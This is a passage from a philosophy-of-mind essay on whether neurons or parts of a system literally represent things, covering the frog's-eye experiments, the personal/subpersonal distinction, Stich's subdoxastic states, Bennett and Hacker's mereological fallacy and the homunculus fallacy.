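# Whether the parts of a mind or a machine can literally represent things

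## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Neuroscientists often describe parts of the brain in words that people ordinarily use only for whole people and animals. They write that neurons detect edges, or that a brain area predicts a reward. Researchers who look inside artificial neural networks have adopted the same habit, and write that a direction in a language model's internal activity represents French. Philosophers of mind disagree about such sentences. Some think they are literally true, some think they are a convenient way of talking, and some think they make no sense. The answer affects what an experimenter can conclude from a recording.

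### The frog's optic nerve

A frog will leap at any object that is the size of an insect and moves like one, but it will starve if the food around it keeps still. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) investigated what the frog's eye sends to its brain. They placed an electrode among the fibres of the optic nerve, each of which is the output branch of one ganglion cell in the retina. The frog's eye faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, on which the experimenters moved small objects with magnets. Earlier physiologists had mostly flashed spots of light at the retina. This group wanted to show the frog a much wider range of things, including edges, corners, dotted patterns and objects a frog might eat.

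Lettvin and colleagues first looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity in a fibre, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, with changes to anything else making little difference. Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One kind fires for as long as a sharp edge sits in its patch of the visual field, another when an edge moves across the patch, and another when the light dims. The experimenters found the fourth kind, the "net convexity detectors", the most remarkable.

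A convexity detector fires when a dark object about three degrees wide or smaller enters its patch of the visual field. It keeps firing if the object stops there, but a tenth of a second of darkness ends the response permanently. It does not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark square, though it does respond to the square's corner. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, they got no response. They then moved a fly-sized object across the photograph and got an excellent response, which vanished when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together.

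They sometimes describe all this as engineers would, writing of fibres that measure a quality or perform an operation on the image. Elsewhere they write that the contrast detector "tells" of a sharp boundary, that the eye "speaks to the brain", and that the convexity detector "remembers" an object that has stopped, by which they mean that it keeps firing. They describe a cell in the part of the frog's brain that receives the optic fibres as "looking at a point" in the image. On the last page they admit that they have been tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers".

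### Three claims about one fibre

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A belief about Paris and a map of Paris both have it, so the term isn't limited to intending to do something. A state's *content* is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. Its *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern that carries the content. A photograph of a woman, her written name and a friend's thought of her are very different vehicles, but all are about the same person. In the frog, the vehicle would be a train of impulses in a single nerve fibre. Its content, if it has any, might be that a small dark thing is moving over there, that a fly is over there, or that food is over there.

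Someone who writes that the fibre tells the brain about a bug may mean any of three things, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the firing *carries information* about bugs, meaning that its occurrence changes the probability that a bug is there. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fly is in the fibre's patch 1 per cent of the time, and that the fibre fires in 90 per cent of those moments and in 2 per cent of all others. Firing then raises the probability of a fly from 1 per cent to about 31 per cent. It also raises the probability of a bead on a string, or of anything else that sets the fibre off. Whenever A makes B more probable, B makes A more probable, so the fly also carries information about the fibre, although nobody thinks that a fly stands for a neuron. Information in this sense also cannot be false. If the object turns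 out to be a black disc on a magnet, someone who knows the odds has not been misled, because the firing only made a fly more probable.

The second claim is that the firing *represents* a bug, which means that it stands for a bug and can do so correctly or incorrectly. The burst that the disc produces is a *misrepresentation* if it represents a fly, but accurate if it represents only a small dark moving thing, and the recordings fit both readings equally well. Lettvin and colleagues named each kind of fibre for the quality that excites it most. That rule leaves almost no room for error, since whatever excites the fibre strongly will usually have the quality. The nickname "bug perceiver" implies a stricter standard, under which responding to a disc is an error, and a defender of the second claim has to explain where that standard comes from, since it doesn't come from the recordings.

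The strongest claim is that the part has an *attitude*, which is a subject's state towards some content, such as believing, wanting or deciding. On this claim, the fibre believes that a fly is there. Many people who accept that the firing represents a fly would resist that. They can point out that a frog leaping at a dangled bit of meat may have made a mistake without any cell in its eye having made one.

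A state can have content without any part of the system being a *subject* to whom things are represented. Talk of one part telling another tends to hide this. A sentence on a page has content, but nothing is represented to the page. Lettvin and colleagues compare the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. His message has content, but the clouds also appear to him, and someone at the station reads what he sends. The researchers call the analogy crude, and one good reason to agree is that it assumes a subject at each end without argument. One can consistently hold that a burst in the optic nerve means "fly" while denying that any part of the frog, as opposed to the whole frog, is told about flies.

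### What "literal" rules out

The sentence "the fibre tells the brain that a bug is near" is literally true, in the usual sense, if it is true when its words have their ordinary meanings. Anyone who denies that it is literally true needs another account of the sentence, and there are four in the literature.

- It may be nonsense, because "tells" applies only to whole creatures, as philosophers who find a fallacy in such talk maintain.
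- It may be a metaphor, by which the writer likens the nerve to a messenger without claiming that it is one.
- It may be fiction or as-if talk, in which the writer treats the fibre as though it had something to report because doing so helps to predict what happens.
- It may use "tells" in a technical sense, with a new and defined meaning, as physicists use "work" in such a way that a person who holds a heavy suitcase still does none.

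A sentence used in a technical sense can be strictly true, so a scientist who says "I don't mean it in the ordinary way" has not yet conceded that the sentence is a figure of speech. Different considerations also bear on the four accounts. A measurement can refute a claim made in a defined technical sense, but no recording from a frog would persuade a philosopher who thinks the sentence is meaningless. A person might also give different verdicts on the three claims about the fibre, taking the talk of information technically, the talk of representation literally and the talk of belief as a joke.

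### Personal and subpersonal explanation

If someone asks why the frog jumped, there are two sorts of answer. One is that it saw a fly and was hungry. The other is that certain fibres fired, their endings excited cells deeper in the brain, and so on down to the muscles of the leg. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the two sorts in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where his own example was pain. He contrasted the level of "people and their sensations and activities" with "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". (With a frog, "personal" has to mean "of the whole animal", and many cognitive scientists read the word that loosely.)

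There is some dispute about why Dennett drew the distinction. Zoe Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014), connects it with a change in psychology. Philosophers had assumed that only whole persons have mental states. In the 1960s, psychologists such as J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave were explaining capacities like depth perception by splitting them into smaller tasks, such as discriminating between inputs, and assigning each task to a subsystem. On Drayson's account, Dennett wanted to show that an explanation could be about parts of a person and still be properly psychological.

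Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, thinks that this conflates two kinds of explanation that Dennett kept apart in 1969. Dennett then accepted explanations that ascribe content to states and events in the nervous system, but emphatically rejected those in which a subsystem believes or infers something. He came to accept the second kind only in work he published in 1978. If Dänzer is right, the young Dennett distinguished between a state that has content and a part that is a subject. He could have accepted that a burst of activity in the optic nerve has content, but he would have refused to call the fibre a perceiver.

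Both commentators agree that the distinction divides explanations or descriptions, and that it does not divide things. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, gives the argument. Some philosophers, Jerry Fodor and William Lycan among them, hold that a belief just is a computational or functional state of some subsystem. Suppose that they are right. Then one and the same state turns up in the personal explanation, under the name "belief", and in the subpersonal explanation, under some technical name. The explanations still differ, but there are no longer two kinds of state to go with them. Whether Fodor and Lycan are in fact right is a further question about the nature of mind, and the distinction was meant to leave it open. (John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby put the distinction to a less neutral use, to separate explanations that give reasons from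 explanations that give causes.)

Calling an explanation "subpersonal" therefore doesn't show whether the states it mentions have content or whether they are beliefs.

### States that feed beliefs without being beliefs

There is, however, a real and related division between beliefs and the psychological states that help to cause them without being beliefs themselves. Stephen Stich (1978) described it in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, and called the second kind of state *subdoxastic*, from the Greek for belief.

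One of Stich's examples is stored grammar. An English speaker who has never studied grammar can hear a new sentence and judge at once whether it is grammatical, without being able to say how. Stich supposes that the mechanism behind the judgement draws on states that store information about the rules of the language. His other main example comes from early vision. Béla Julesz, a vision scientist, showed people two identical patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye, and they saw a flat surface. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Something in the visual system must register the small mismatch between the two eyes, but the viewer believes only that some dots look nearer and does not know why.

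Stich gives two reasons why it seems so obvious that these states are not beliefs. The first is that people have access to their beliefs. A normal adult who believes something can generally become aware of believing it, and can say so when asked. People cannot report the rules of their own grammar in this way, so linguists have to infer them.

The second is what Stich calls inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield a new one. In Stich's example, suppose your brain has stored a certain rule *r* of English grammar, and you believe that if *r* is a rule of English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although a linguist who *believes* that *r* is a rule will do so at once. The stored rule affects your beliefs in only a few fixed ways, mainly through what you take people to have said and which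 sentences sound right to you. Dennett makes a related point about access. He observes that some stages of visual processing must have access to information about the inner ear and about rapid eye movements, although the person has no such access.

A third example from Stich shows why he wanted both tests. In an experiment by E. H. Hess, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, but they could not say what the difference was. Some of them might well have noticed the pupils if asked, so access is not wholly missing, and Stich concedes that the intuition against belief is weaker here than in the other cases. He rests his verdict against belief on isolation, because before anyone points out the pupils, the men make none of the further inferences that a belief about pupil size would support.

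These two tests make somewhat more concrete the difference between representing and believing, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman had tried to eliminate. He argued that inference in perception begins with the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can take part in inference, so retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich finds it plausible that inference begins early in perception, though he treats this as an empirical question that nobody had yet settled. He rejects the premise that only beliefs can take part in inference. Harman also had no good answer when asked what the content of a retinal belief is, and suggested that it might be impossible to put into words. Stich avoids this problem because he thinks a state can have an ordinary content that nobody believes.

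He is much more casual about what it takes to have a content. On his view, to say that a state represents that *p* is to say that it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting way, for instance in what causes it or what follows from it. He requires no minimum degree of resemblance, and how much is enough depends on the project. The frog's fibre therefore easily counts as representing a fly, because a burst in the fibre and a belief about a fly share at least one usual cause. But this also makes representation partly a matter of convenience, so someone who wanted to know whether the fibre *really* represents a fly, regardless of anyone's project, would get no answer.

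### Three meanings of "subpersonal state"

Stich's word never caught on. Philosophers kept his distinction but adopted Dennett's label, calling beliefs "personal states" and things like stored grammar "subpersonal states". Drayson finds that, as a result, the phrase "subpersonal state" now has three meanings.

The broadest use of "subpersonal" covers every state that appears in a psychological theory of a person's parts. Martin Davies uses the term this way, so beliefs count as subpersonal if they are computational states of a subsystem. Fodor cites Dennett for the term but uses it more narrowly, only for states that correspond to nothing in everyday psychology, which Stich calls subdoxastic. This use excludes beliefs by definition. McDowell and Hornsby use the term for physiological states to which no psychological description applies.

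Drayson shows the damage with an argument of José Bermúdez's about Fodor's theory of thought, on which to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Fodor's theory is a hypothesis about subpersonal cognitive architecture.
2. Subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation and self-criticism.
3. Therefore Fodor's theory cannot account for our ability to evaluate and criticise our own thinking.

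The first premise is true if "subpersonal" has its broadest meaning, since Fodor's theory describes the computational parts of a thinker. The second, for which Bermúdez cites Stich, is true only of subdoxastic states. Fodor's theory includes such states, but it also includes the ones he identifies with beliefs, and nothing in Stich suggests that those are isolated. No single meaning of "subpersonal" makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow. Fodor's theory may still fail to explain self-criticism, but showing that would take a different argument.

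Drayson advises writers to say whether they mean explanations or states, and to stop using "the subpersonal" by itself. Not everyone has followed this advice. In *Constructing Persons*, Westfall sorts the states and processes that psychology posits, and counts as personal those that correspond to the kinds used in everyday psychology. This distinction is reasonable, provided that the reader knows it differs from Dennett's.

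Dänzer tries to define the personal and subpersonal levels, which Dennett never did. A statement is at the personal level if it is *transparently* about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and at the subpersonal level if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that the subject matter is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and has the concepts needed to classify it. This qualification is meant to handle views like Fodor's and Lycan's. If beliefs are internal computational states, then "Paul believes that snow is white" is about Paul's internal states, but not obviously so, and it therefore stays at the personal level whether or not that view of belief is right.

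Dänzer's proposal differs from Drayson's in two ways. Drayson suggested in 2012 that personal explanations cite earlier events, as when a thrown stone explains a broken window, and that subpersonal explanations cite components, as when molecular structure explains how glass shatters. Dänzer replies that cognitive science has many explanations in which one event in a subsystem leads to another, and that these are surely subpersonal. Dänzer also counts purely neurological statements as subpersonal, whereas Drayson required some psychological vocabulary. Because the proposal is so simple, it also classes "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as a subpersonal statement. Dänzer accepts this odd result because any line between the parts that matter to the mind and the parts that do not would itself be open to dispute.

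The definition sorts statements about the frog clearly if "person" is extended to cover the animal. "The frog saw a fly" is a personal-level statement. "The fibre fired at forty impulses a second" is subpersonal because it is about a part of the frog. "The fibre perceived a bug" is subpersonal for the same reason, even though it uses a psychological verb. A critic who thinks that no fibre could perceive anything can accept this classification and still deny that the sentence is true, or even that it makes sense.

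## The objection that only whole creatures can represent

Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher and scholar of Ludwig Wittgenstein, are the best-known critics who find no sense in a sentence like "the fibre perceived a bug". In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accused leading brain scientists of describing the brain in words that make sense only when applied to whole animals. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives several examples, including Francis Crick saying that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions, and David Marr that it represents information. Bennett and Hacker think such statements are neither true nor false because they have no meaning.

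### The argument in steps

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines an opponent who accuses him of holding that there is no pain without pain behaviour. He replies that one can say "only of a living human being and what resembles (behaves like)" one that it has sensations, sees, is blind or is conscious. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, defend the case that they built on this remark. In steps, it runs:

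1. A sentence that makes no sense is neither true nor false, and it cannot explain anything.
2. It makes sense to ascribe a psychological attribute, such as believing or deciding, to a thing only if it makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in ways that show the attribute.
3. It makes no sense to describe a brain, or a part of one, as behaving in those ways.
4. So, if the words keep their ordinary meanings, it makes no sense to say that a brain or a part of one believes or decides.
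5. Neuroscientists who write that the brain believes or decides are using the words with their ordinary meanings.
6. So what they write is neither true nor false.

One of Bennett and Hacker's examples is a small child who thinks that the cat is under the sofa. She may toddle over, look underneath, and seem puzzled when she finds no cat. A prefrontal cortex cannot do any of this, and it is hard to say what it would even mean for a cortex to look under a sofa. Bennett and Hacker often write that the animal sees, not its cortex. They mean this as a reminder of how the word "see" works rather than a denial, because they think "the cortex sees" is senseless, and a senseless sentence has no true denial.

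Bennett and Hacker call this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They argue that a man thinks but his brain does not, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. Aristotle had made a similar point about the soul. In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny called the same mistake the "homunculus fallacy", after the little man that a bad theory of vision puts inside the head. Bennett and Hacker changed the name because they found that neuroscientists would dismiss the little man as childish and then still credit the brain with psychological attributes.

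"Fallacy" is a loose word for it, as they admit in an endnote. A fallacy is an invalid inference, and someone who writes "the brain decides" has not yet inferred anything. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, call it an "illicit predication", meaning that it joins a predicate to a subject it cannot apply to. Invalid inferences then follow from it. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, gives Kenny's example of someone who infers that because a word applies to a person, it may also apply to the person's brain.

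Many of the misreadings that Smit and Hacker want to correct come from debates about whether the mind is physical. The objection doesn't require the mind to be non-physical, and a materialist could accept everything Bennett and Hacker say about brains. They point out that a clock keeps time by entirely mechanical means, although no single component keeps time.

The name is also misleading because the six steps above do not depend on the distinction between parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker apply some psychological words to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. They also say that people who think computers literally remember or calculate are mistaken, but are not committing a mereological fallacy. Steps 2 and 3 would count against a brain even if it were not part of anything.

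### Behaviour and the meaning of psychological words

One might object to step 2 that behaviour is only evidence of pain or belief, as smoke is evidence of fire. Bennett and Hacker reply that people could discover that smoke goes with fire only because they could already recognise fire without it. If all our evidence of other people's pain were like smoke, nobody could have discovered that it goes with pain. They conclude that some behaviour must count as evidence of pain because of what "pain" means. They call such behaviour a *criterion* and think children learn the word by learning its criteria.

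A sceptic could answer that each of us discovers the connection in our own case, by noticing that we cry out when we hurt. Wittgenstein's followers reply with his argument against a private language. *Explaining How the Mind Works* (Trigg and Kalish, 2011) gives a version in which Paul resolves to do something whenever a certain inner item appears that only he can inspect. There is then no difference between the right item appearing and only seeming to him to appear, so he has no rule that he could break. If this is correct, nobody could give "pain" its meaning by attending to a private sensation. The private language argument is among the most disputed in philosophy, and step 2 depends on it more than it appears to.

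Critics often mistake step 2 for behaviourism. In *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024), Hacker explains that it would be wrong to say there is no pain without pain behaviour, because people can hide their pain. It is better to say there is no pain without the *possibility* of such behaviour, but a patient completely paralysed by an injection of curare before surgery may still feel pain. The possibility must therefore be logical, by which Hacker means that it must at least make sense to describe the creature as showing pain. A paralysed patient meets this condition, but in his view a brain doesn't.

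John Searle, a philosopher who holds that consciousness is a feature of the brain, accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing pain with the evidence for it. They replied that they had only described the rules for using the word, which they compared to the rules of tennis, as distinct from whether anybody is playing. *Do Brains Think?*, a paper on the dispute, finds Searle's charge unsustainable, and the charge does seem to miss what they wrote.

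The same paper suggests that a more powerful objection comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no sharp line between sentences that are true because of what words mean and sentences that are true because of how things are. If he was right, a discovery about brains could change what counts as believing. Bennett and Hacker reply that zoology did not confirm that vixens are female, and that the success of Newton's mechanics did not confirm the theorems of calculus.

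These examples show that some truths can be known without experiment, but "believes" has no two-word definition like that of "vixen". "Acid" may be a closer comparison. People once recognised acids by their sour taste, and chemists now define them by how they react, so the word covers many substances that nobody has ever tasted. The argument about smoke and fire shows that speakers must start with some criteria they did not discover, but it does not show that those criteria can never be replaced. Bennett and Hacker would say that the chemists introduced a new concept under an old name. They have no objection to that, but they object when scientists who do this claim to be using the old concept.

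### Stretching a word to fit a part

Dennett partly agrees with this objection. According to Metapsychology's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of the published exchange, he complained that he had made many of the same points some thirty years earlier. He accepts that parts of the brain should not be credited with fully fledged belief. But he holds that, as an empirical fact, they do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor when she barely knows what a doctor is. Dennett suggests that part of an adult's brain can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door ahead.

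Bennett and Hacker accept the description of the child but reject the comparison with parts of a brain. The child says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, so she meets some of the criteria for believing that he is one, though she fails others. They say that a part of a brain meets none of these criteria. They add that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as brain processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

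Bennett and Hacker's own account of perception weakens their argument. They write that an animal shows that it perceives by responding differently to different perceptible things. The frog's convexity detector does this too, since it fires for a fly-sized object and not for a photograph of grass. Bennett and Hacker could reply that perceiving belongs to creatures that also act, as a frog does when it leaps, and that a nerve fibre never acts. This is a fair reason to deny that the fibre perceives in the full sense. But the fibre still meets part of one criterion, and they thought meeting part was enough in the case of the child's half-belief.

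A word can be extended to things that meet none of its old criteria. Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists often extend concepts by analogy, and they praise physicists for modelling electricity on the flow of water because the analogy produced a testable mathematical theory. Yet electric current is not wet and cannot be poured, so it fails the ordinary tests for a flowing liquid about as badly as a neuron fails the tests for belief. Bennett and Hacker complain that Dennett's talk of half-beliefs has produced nothing comparable to the physicists' theory. A scientist could answer that complaint with better results, and it gives no reason to think that the extended use is senseless.

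Bennett and Hacker make the same shift when they discuss split-brain patients. Surgeons have treated some people by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. These patients behave oddly in experiments that show a picture to only one half. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one hemisphere does not know what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut and the hemispheres' different functions already explain as much as anyone can currently explain, and that talk of what a hemisphere knows adds nothing. They may be right, but a reader can tell that a sentence adds nothing to the known facts only by understanding it well enough to compare it with them.

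Much therefore depends on step 5, the claim that scientists use the words in their ordinary senses. Balderas Rosas lists four ways in which, on Bennett and Hacker's own account, a writer can escape the charge: using the word in a derivative sense, extending it by analogy, using it as a mere homonym, or speaking figuratively. Bennett and Hacker think it is obvious from neuroscientists' writings that neuroscientists usually do none of these. They cite the biologist J. Z. Young, who wrote that the brain contains knowledge and information just as books and computers do. Books contain knowledge in the everyday sense, so Young seems to have meant the word that way.

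Some other texts support Bennett and Hacker. Mudrik (2023) reviewed the popular book *Welcome to Your Brain* and found descriptions of brains that intend, want to sleep and even lie, while "we", their owners, have different wishes. *Me & My Brain* calls this the double-subject fallacy, as in "my brain knew before I did". It finds the pattern in both peer-reviewed articles and popular books, and argues that it is often more than a figure of speech. This complaint is narrower than Bennett and Hacker's and easier to defend. A writer who treats a person and their brain as rival thinkers has plainly kept part of the ordinary meaning of "know", because otherwise the two could not disagree.

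Carrie Figdor holds that psychological words keep their ordinary reference when scientists apply them to parts, and she rejects Bennett and Hacker's whole approach. In her 2018 chapter *The Nonsense View*, she argues that their criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know of it do not endorse it. The claim about neuroscientists is too sweeping, since Bennett is a neuroscientist and so is Mudrik, who applies the criticism with approval. Figdor's other charge is more serious. Bennett and Hacker's standard is how competent speakers use a word, and neuroscientists are competent speakers who apply "decides" to brain areas and understand one another when they do. Anyone who excludes their usage needs a reason beyond the fact that other people talk differently. Step 2 is meant to supply that reason, so whether Figdor's charge succeeds depends on the dispute about criteria.

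### Whether the brain is part of a person

Searle also objected to the word "mereological", arguing that the brain is part of the person's body, not part of the person. The philosopher Rom Harré similarly held that a body is not part of a person in the relevant sense, and that organs are tools a person uses to perform tasks. Hacker (2013) replied to Harré in *Before the Mereological Fallacy*.

Bennett and Hacker concede that it sounds odd to call a brain part of a *person*. This is because, they say, "person" refers to human beings as bearers of rights and responsibilities, largely without regard to their physical makeup. Jack's brain is still part of Jack, who is a human being, and Wittgenstein's remark was about human beings. This answer seems good enough, and the objection could not have weakened the argument much anyway, since the argument does not include the claim that the brain is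 part of anything.

An opposite reply is that a person is a brain. If Paul is his brain, then saying that his brain judges is just saying that Paul judges. Searle came close to this view when he described human beings as embodied brains. Bennett and Hacker answer that Searle would then weigh three pounds, be seven inches tall and have no brain, since brains do not have brains. They see his view as a materialist version of Descartes's, with the brain in place of the soul. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, reports that they criticize neuroscience in general on the same grounds, arguing that its theory remains largely dualistic even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain.

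Trigg and Kalish add that the identity of persons and brains could not be an empirical discovery, because nobody knows what would count as evidence for it. Defenders of the identity sometimes cite long-term potentiation, in which a synapse becomes more sensitive the more often it is active, and call this a kind of learning. Trigg and Kalish accept the phrase as a catchy label but deny that it helps to show that people are brains. For that, human learning would have to consist in such changes, and calling the changes learning does not show that it does.

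Searle made a better point about location. He said that consciousness happens in the brain, just as digestion happens in the stomach. Bennett and Hacker agree that where something happens is a separate question from who does it, and that their main argument concerns only who does it. They still deny that thinking happens in the brain. If someone asks where you decided to marry, they say, the answer is wherever you were at the time, never "in the prefrontal lobes". But you could also say that you digested your lunch on the train, and the digestion still happened in your stomach. Their example shows only that people who ask where someone made a decision usually want to know where that person was.

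He also warned that their view would harm research, because no one who accepted it could investigate how the brain causes visual experience. They reply that scientists can still look for the neural processes without which an animal could not see, and that their advice affects only how the results are described. But they also call some research questions futile, including the binding problem, which asks how the brain puts together features such as colour and movement that it processes in different places. A researcher who took their advice would stop working on that problem.

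### From "believes" to "represents"

The argument so far concerns believing, deciding and seeing. It does not carry over to "represents" as it stands, because many things that represent do not behave at all. If step 2 applied to "represents", it would be nonsense to say that a street map represents a city. To extend the objection, its defenders need a further premise about what representing requires.

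Bennett and Hacker argue that maps and codes depend on conventions and users. Dennett had argued that patterns of firing in the visual cortex have the geometry of images and are maps of what the animal sees, and that experiments must settle whether they work as images. Bennett and Hacker reply that neurophysiologists have discovered a mapping, a systematic correspondence between points in the visual field and cells in the cortex, and that a mapping is not a map. To use a map, one must be able to read it, know its conventions of projection and find one's way by it. A brain has no eyes to read with, and no conventions govern how the visual field projects onto the cortex. Similarly, they argue that a code exists only where the people who send and receive messages have agreed on it, so in that sense there could not be a neural code.

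This argument sets conditions for being a map and claims that the cortex does not meet them, which would make "there is a map in the visual cortex" false rather than meaningless. The conditions are open to challenge. People use paper maps by reading them according to conventions, but a robot vacuum cleaner steers around a flat using a floor plan stored in its memory, and nothing in it has eyes to read the plan. Bennett and Hacker could reply that the plan counts as a map only because engineers designed it to be one. That reply would rule out, by definition, all representation outside people and their artefacts, and it would need an argument against those who think that natural selection, or an animal's own learning, can do what the engineers did.

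The objection barely affects the claim that parts of a creature can carry information. Bennett and Hacker observe that one can derive information about past years from the rings of a tree, though they deny that either the tree or the brain encodes information. The claim that the frog's fibre carries information about flies requires only that one can likewise derive that information from the fibre.

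Trigg and Kalish are more willing to let scientists keep the word "represent", provided two senses are kept apart. In the ordinary sense, Paul represents a gun as having gone off when he states or judges that it did. His act may be reasonable or unreasonable, and his statement may be true or false. In a technical sense, a pattern of firing represents something in the surroundings because the two vary together as cause and effect. Trigg and Kalish find no obvious confusion in this, but say that such a pattern cannot be true or false, any more than a footprint can. Their technical sense therefore leaves out the possibility of error, which distinguishes representing from carrying information. Later they loosen the definition and allow brain states to count as representations because of their causal roles, but they do not say whether a causal role could make such a state incorrect.

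They mainly object to the idea that cognition is computation on mental representations. They ask who does the computing. If the person does it, it must be something a person could do knowingly. People can turn doorknobs on purpose as well as without noticing, but nobody could deliberately perform the computations cognitive scientists describe. The person's representations would also be private items, which the private language argument rules out. If the brain does it, and if the computing is the thinking, the theory implies that brains think, which is the mereological fallacy. Trigg and Kalish avoid this fallacy by denying that the computing is the thinking. They call the computing an *enabling condition*, like the oxygen in a burning building. The fire could not burn without oxygen, but oxygen neither makes up the fire nor started it.

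Their case against the second option has a gap. They argue that if Paul's judging consists in a process in his brain, then his brain judges and Paul does not. But a boxer's punch consists largely in the movement of an arm, and it is still the boxer who punches. Similarly, Paul's judging might consist in a process in his brain even though only Paul judges. A philosopher who holds that beliefs are contentful states of the brain can therefore agree with Bennett and Hacker that brains don't believe anything.

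Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, defends the scientists more directly. He argues that there is no confusion in saying that the brain represents the world, and he uses the idea of a *model* from the philosophy of science to explain one thing this might mean. A model is typically a simplified structure that scientists use to describe something more complicated, as a frictionless slope is used to describe a real one. Crane treats beliefs and other attitudes as models too. If this works, the sentence has a sense, and the charge of nonsense fails against anyone who uses it in that sense. Bennett and Hacker could still reply that this is a new sense that does not derive from the ordinary one. They could also ask what makes a model of this kind the right one for a given brain, since the features left out of a model of a slope are chosen by the person making it and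 not determined by the slope.

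## Explaining a mind by simpler parts without a regress

Even if Bennett and Hacker are wrong, and it makes sense to say that part of a brain sees, saying so might explain nothing. If a woman sees a tree because something in her head looks at an image of it, then that inner looking needs an explanation too, and adding a second viewer inside the first would only postpone the explanation. This mistake is called the *homunculus fallacy*.

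Kenny, who named the fallacy, defined it more broadly, as "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". That definition also covers the mereological fallacy, but Drayson points out that the mereological fallacy is a misuse of concepts, while the homunculus fallacy is a failure to explain. Keil (2010), in *Über den Homunkulus-Fehlschluß*, also thinks that listing forbidden words misdirects the debate, which should focus on what a theorist claims to have explained by using them.

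Keil's main example is a puzzle about the retina. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that the lens of the eye throws an upside-down image onto the retina. He wondered why the world doesn't look upside down, and searched in vain for a place in the eye where the rays might cross again. This is a puzzle only if someone is looking at the retinal image, and nobody is, since the cells of the retina just absorb light and send signals on. Keil adds that the picture a doctor can see on a patient's retina is reflected light, while the cells are affected only by the light they absorb. René Descartes partly saw the problem. He warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain, but then had the soul encounter an image in the pineal gland, as Kenny (2013) recounts in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*. Kenny says that whatever needed explaining turns up again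 "grinning and unexplained" in the little man.

### Less and less clever parts

In 1961 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that a theory can harmlessly include little men in the head as long as none of them can do what the whole person does. Jerry Fodor illustrated the idea in 1968 with a little man who keeps a library in someone's head. When she wants to tie her shoes, he takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows the instructions. This explains very little until the theorist keeps breaking the instructions into smaller ones and reaches steps simple enough for the nervous system to carry out directly.

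Dennett found the same method in artificial intelligence. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes a passage from his *Brainstorms* (1978) in which a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the computer into subsystems that evaluate, remember and so on. Each subsystem is a homunculus made up of less clever homunculi. Eventually the homunculi need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when directed to, and a machine can replace them.

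Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, argues that the parts of a mind must be less clever than the whole only because psychologists want to know what a capacity consists in. He notes that an animal may digest its food partly because a parasite inside it can digest food, and that nobody finds this explanation empty. Similarly, if surgeons opened a man's head and found intelligent little men connected to his eyes and muscles, they would learn a lot about how he avoids walking into walls. Sober concludes that clever homunculi could explain particular events but not kinds of event. A little man's looking might explain why someone sees this page now, but not what seeing is, because the little man sees too.

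### Adding 27 and 35

A woman who adds 27 and 35 to check a bill understands the question and knows what numbers are. One explanation of how she gets the answer divides the work among four parts. A selector picks out the digits in each column, starting from the right, an adder adds two digits, a store holds the carry, and a writer writes down digits. In the first column, the adder adds 7 and 5 to get 12, so the writer puts down 2 and the store holds 1. In the next column, the adder adds 2 and 3 to get 5, then adds the carried 1 to get 6. The writer puts the 6 to the left of the 2, which makes 62.

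We no longer need the word "understands" to describe the parts at this level. The digit adder doesn't use the fact that the 2 in 27 means twenty, and no part has to know why carrying works. But the carry keeper still has to remember the carry.

The next step is to explain the digit adder. Suppose it has a table of a hundred sums, with rows and columns labelled from 0 to 9. It finds the row whose label matches the first digit and the column whose label matches the second, and copies the entry where they cross. Now no part of the system can add, even with single digits. The part that uses the table still has to compare a digit with a label, and the table is a kind of memory.

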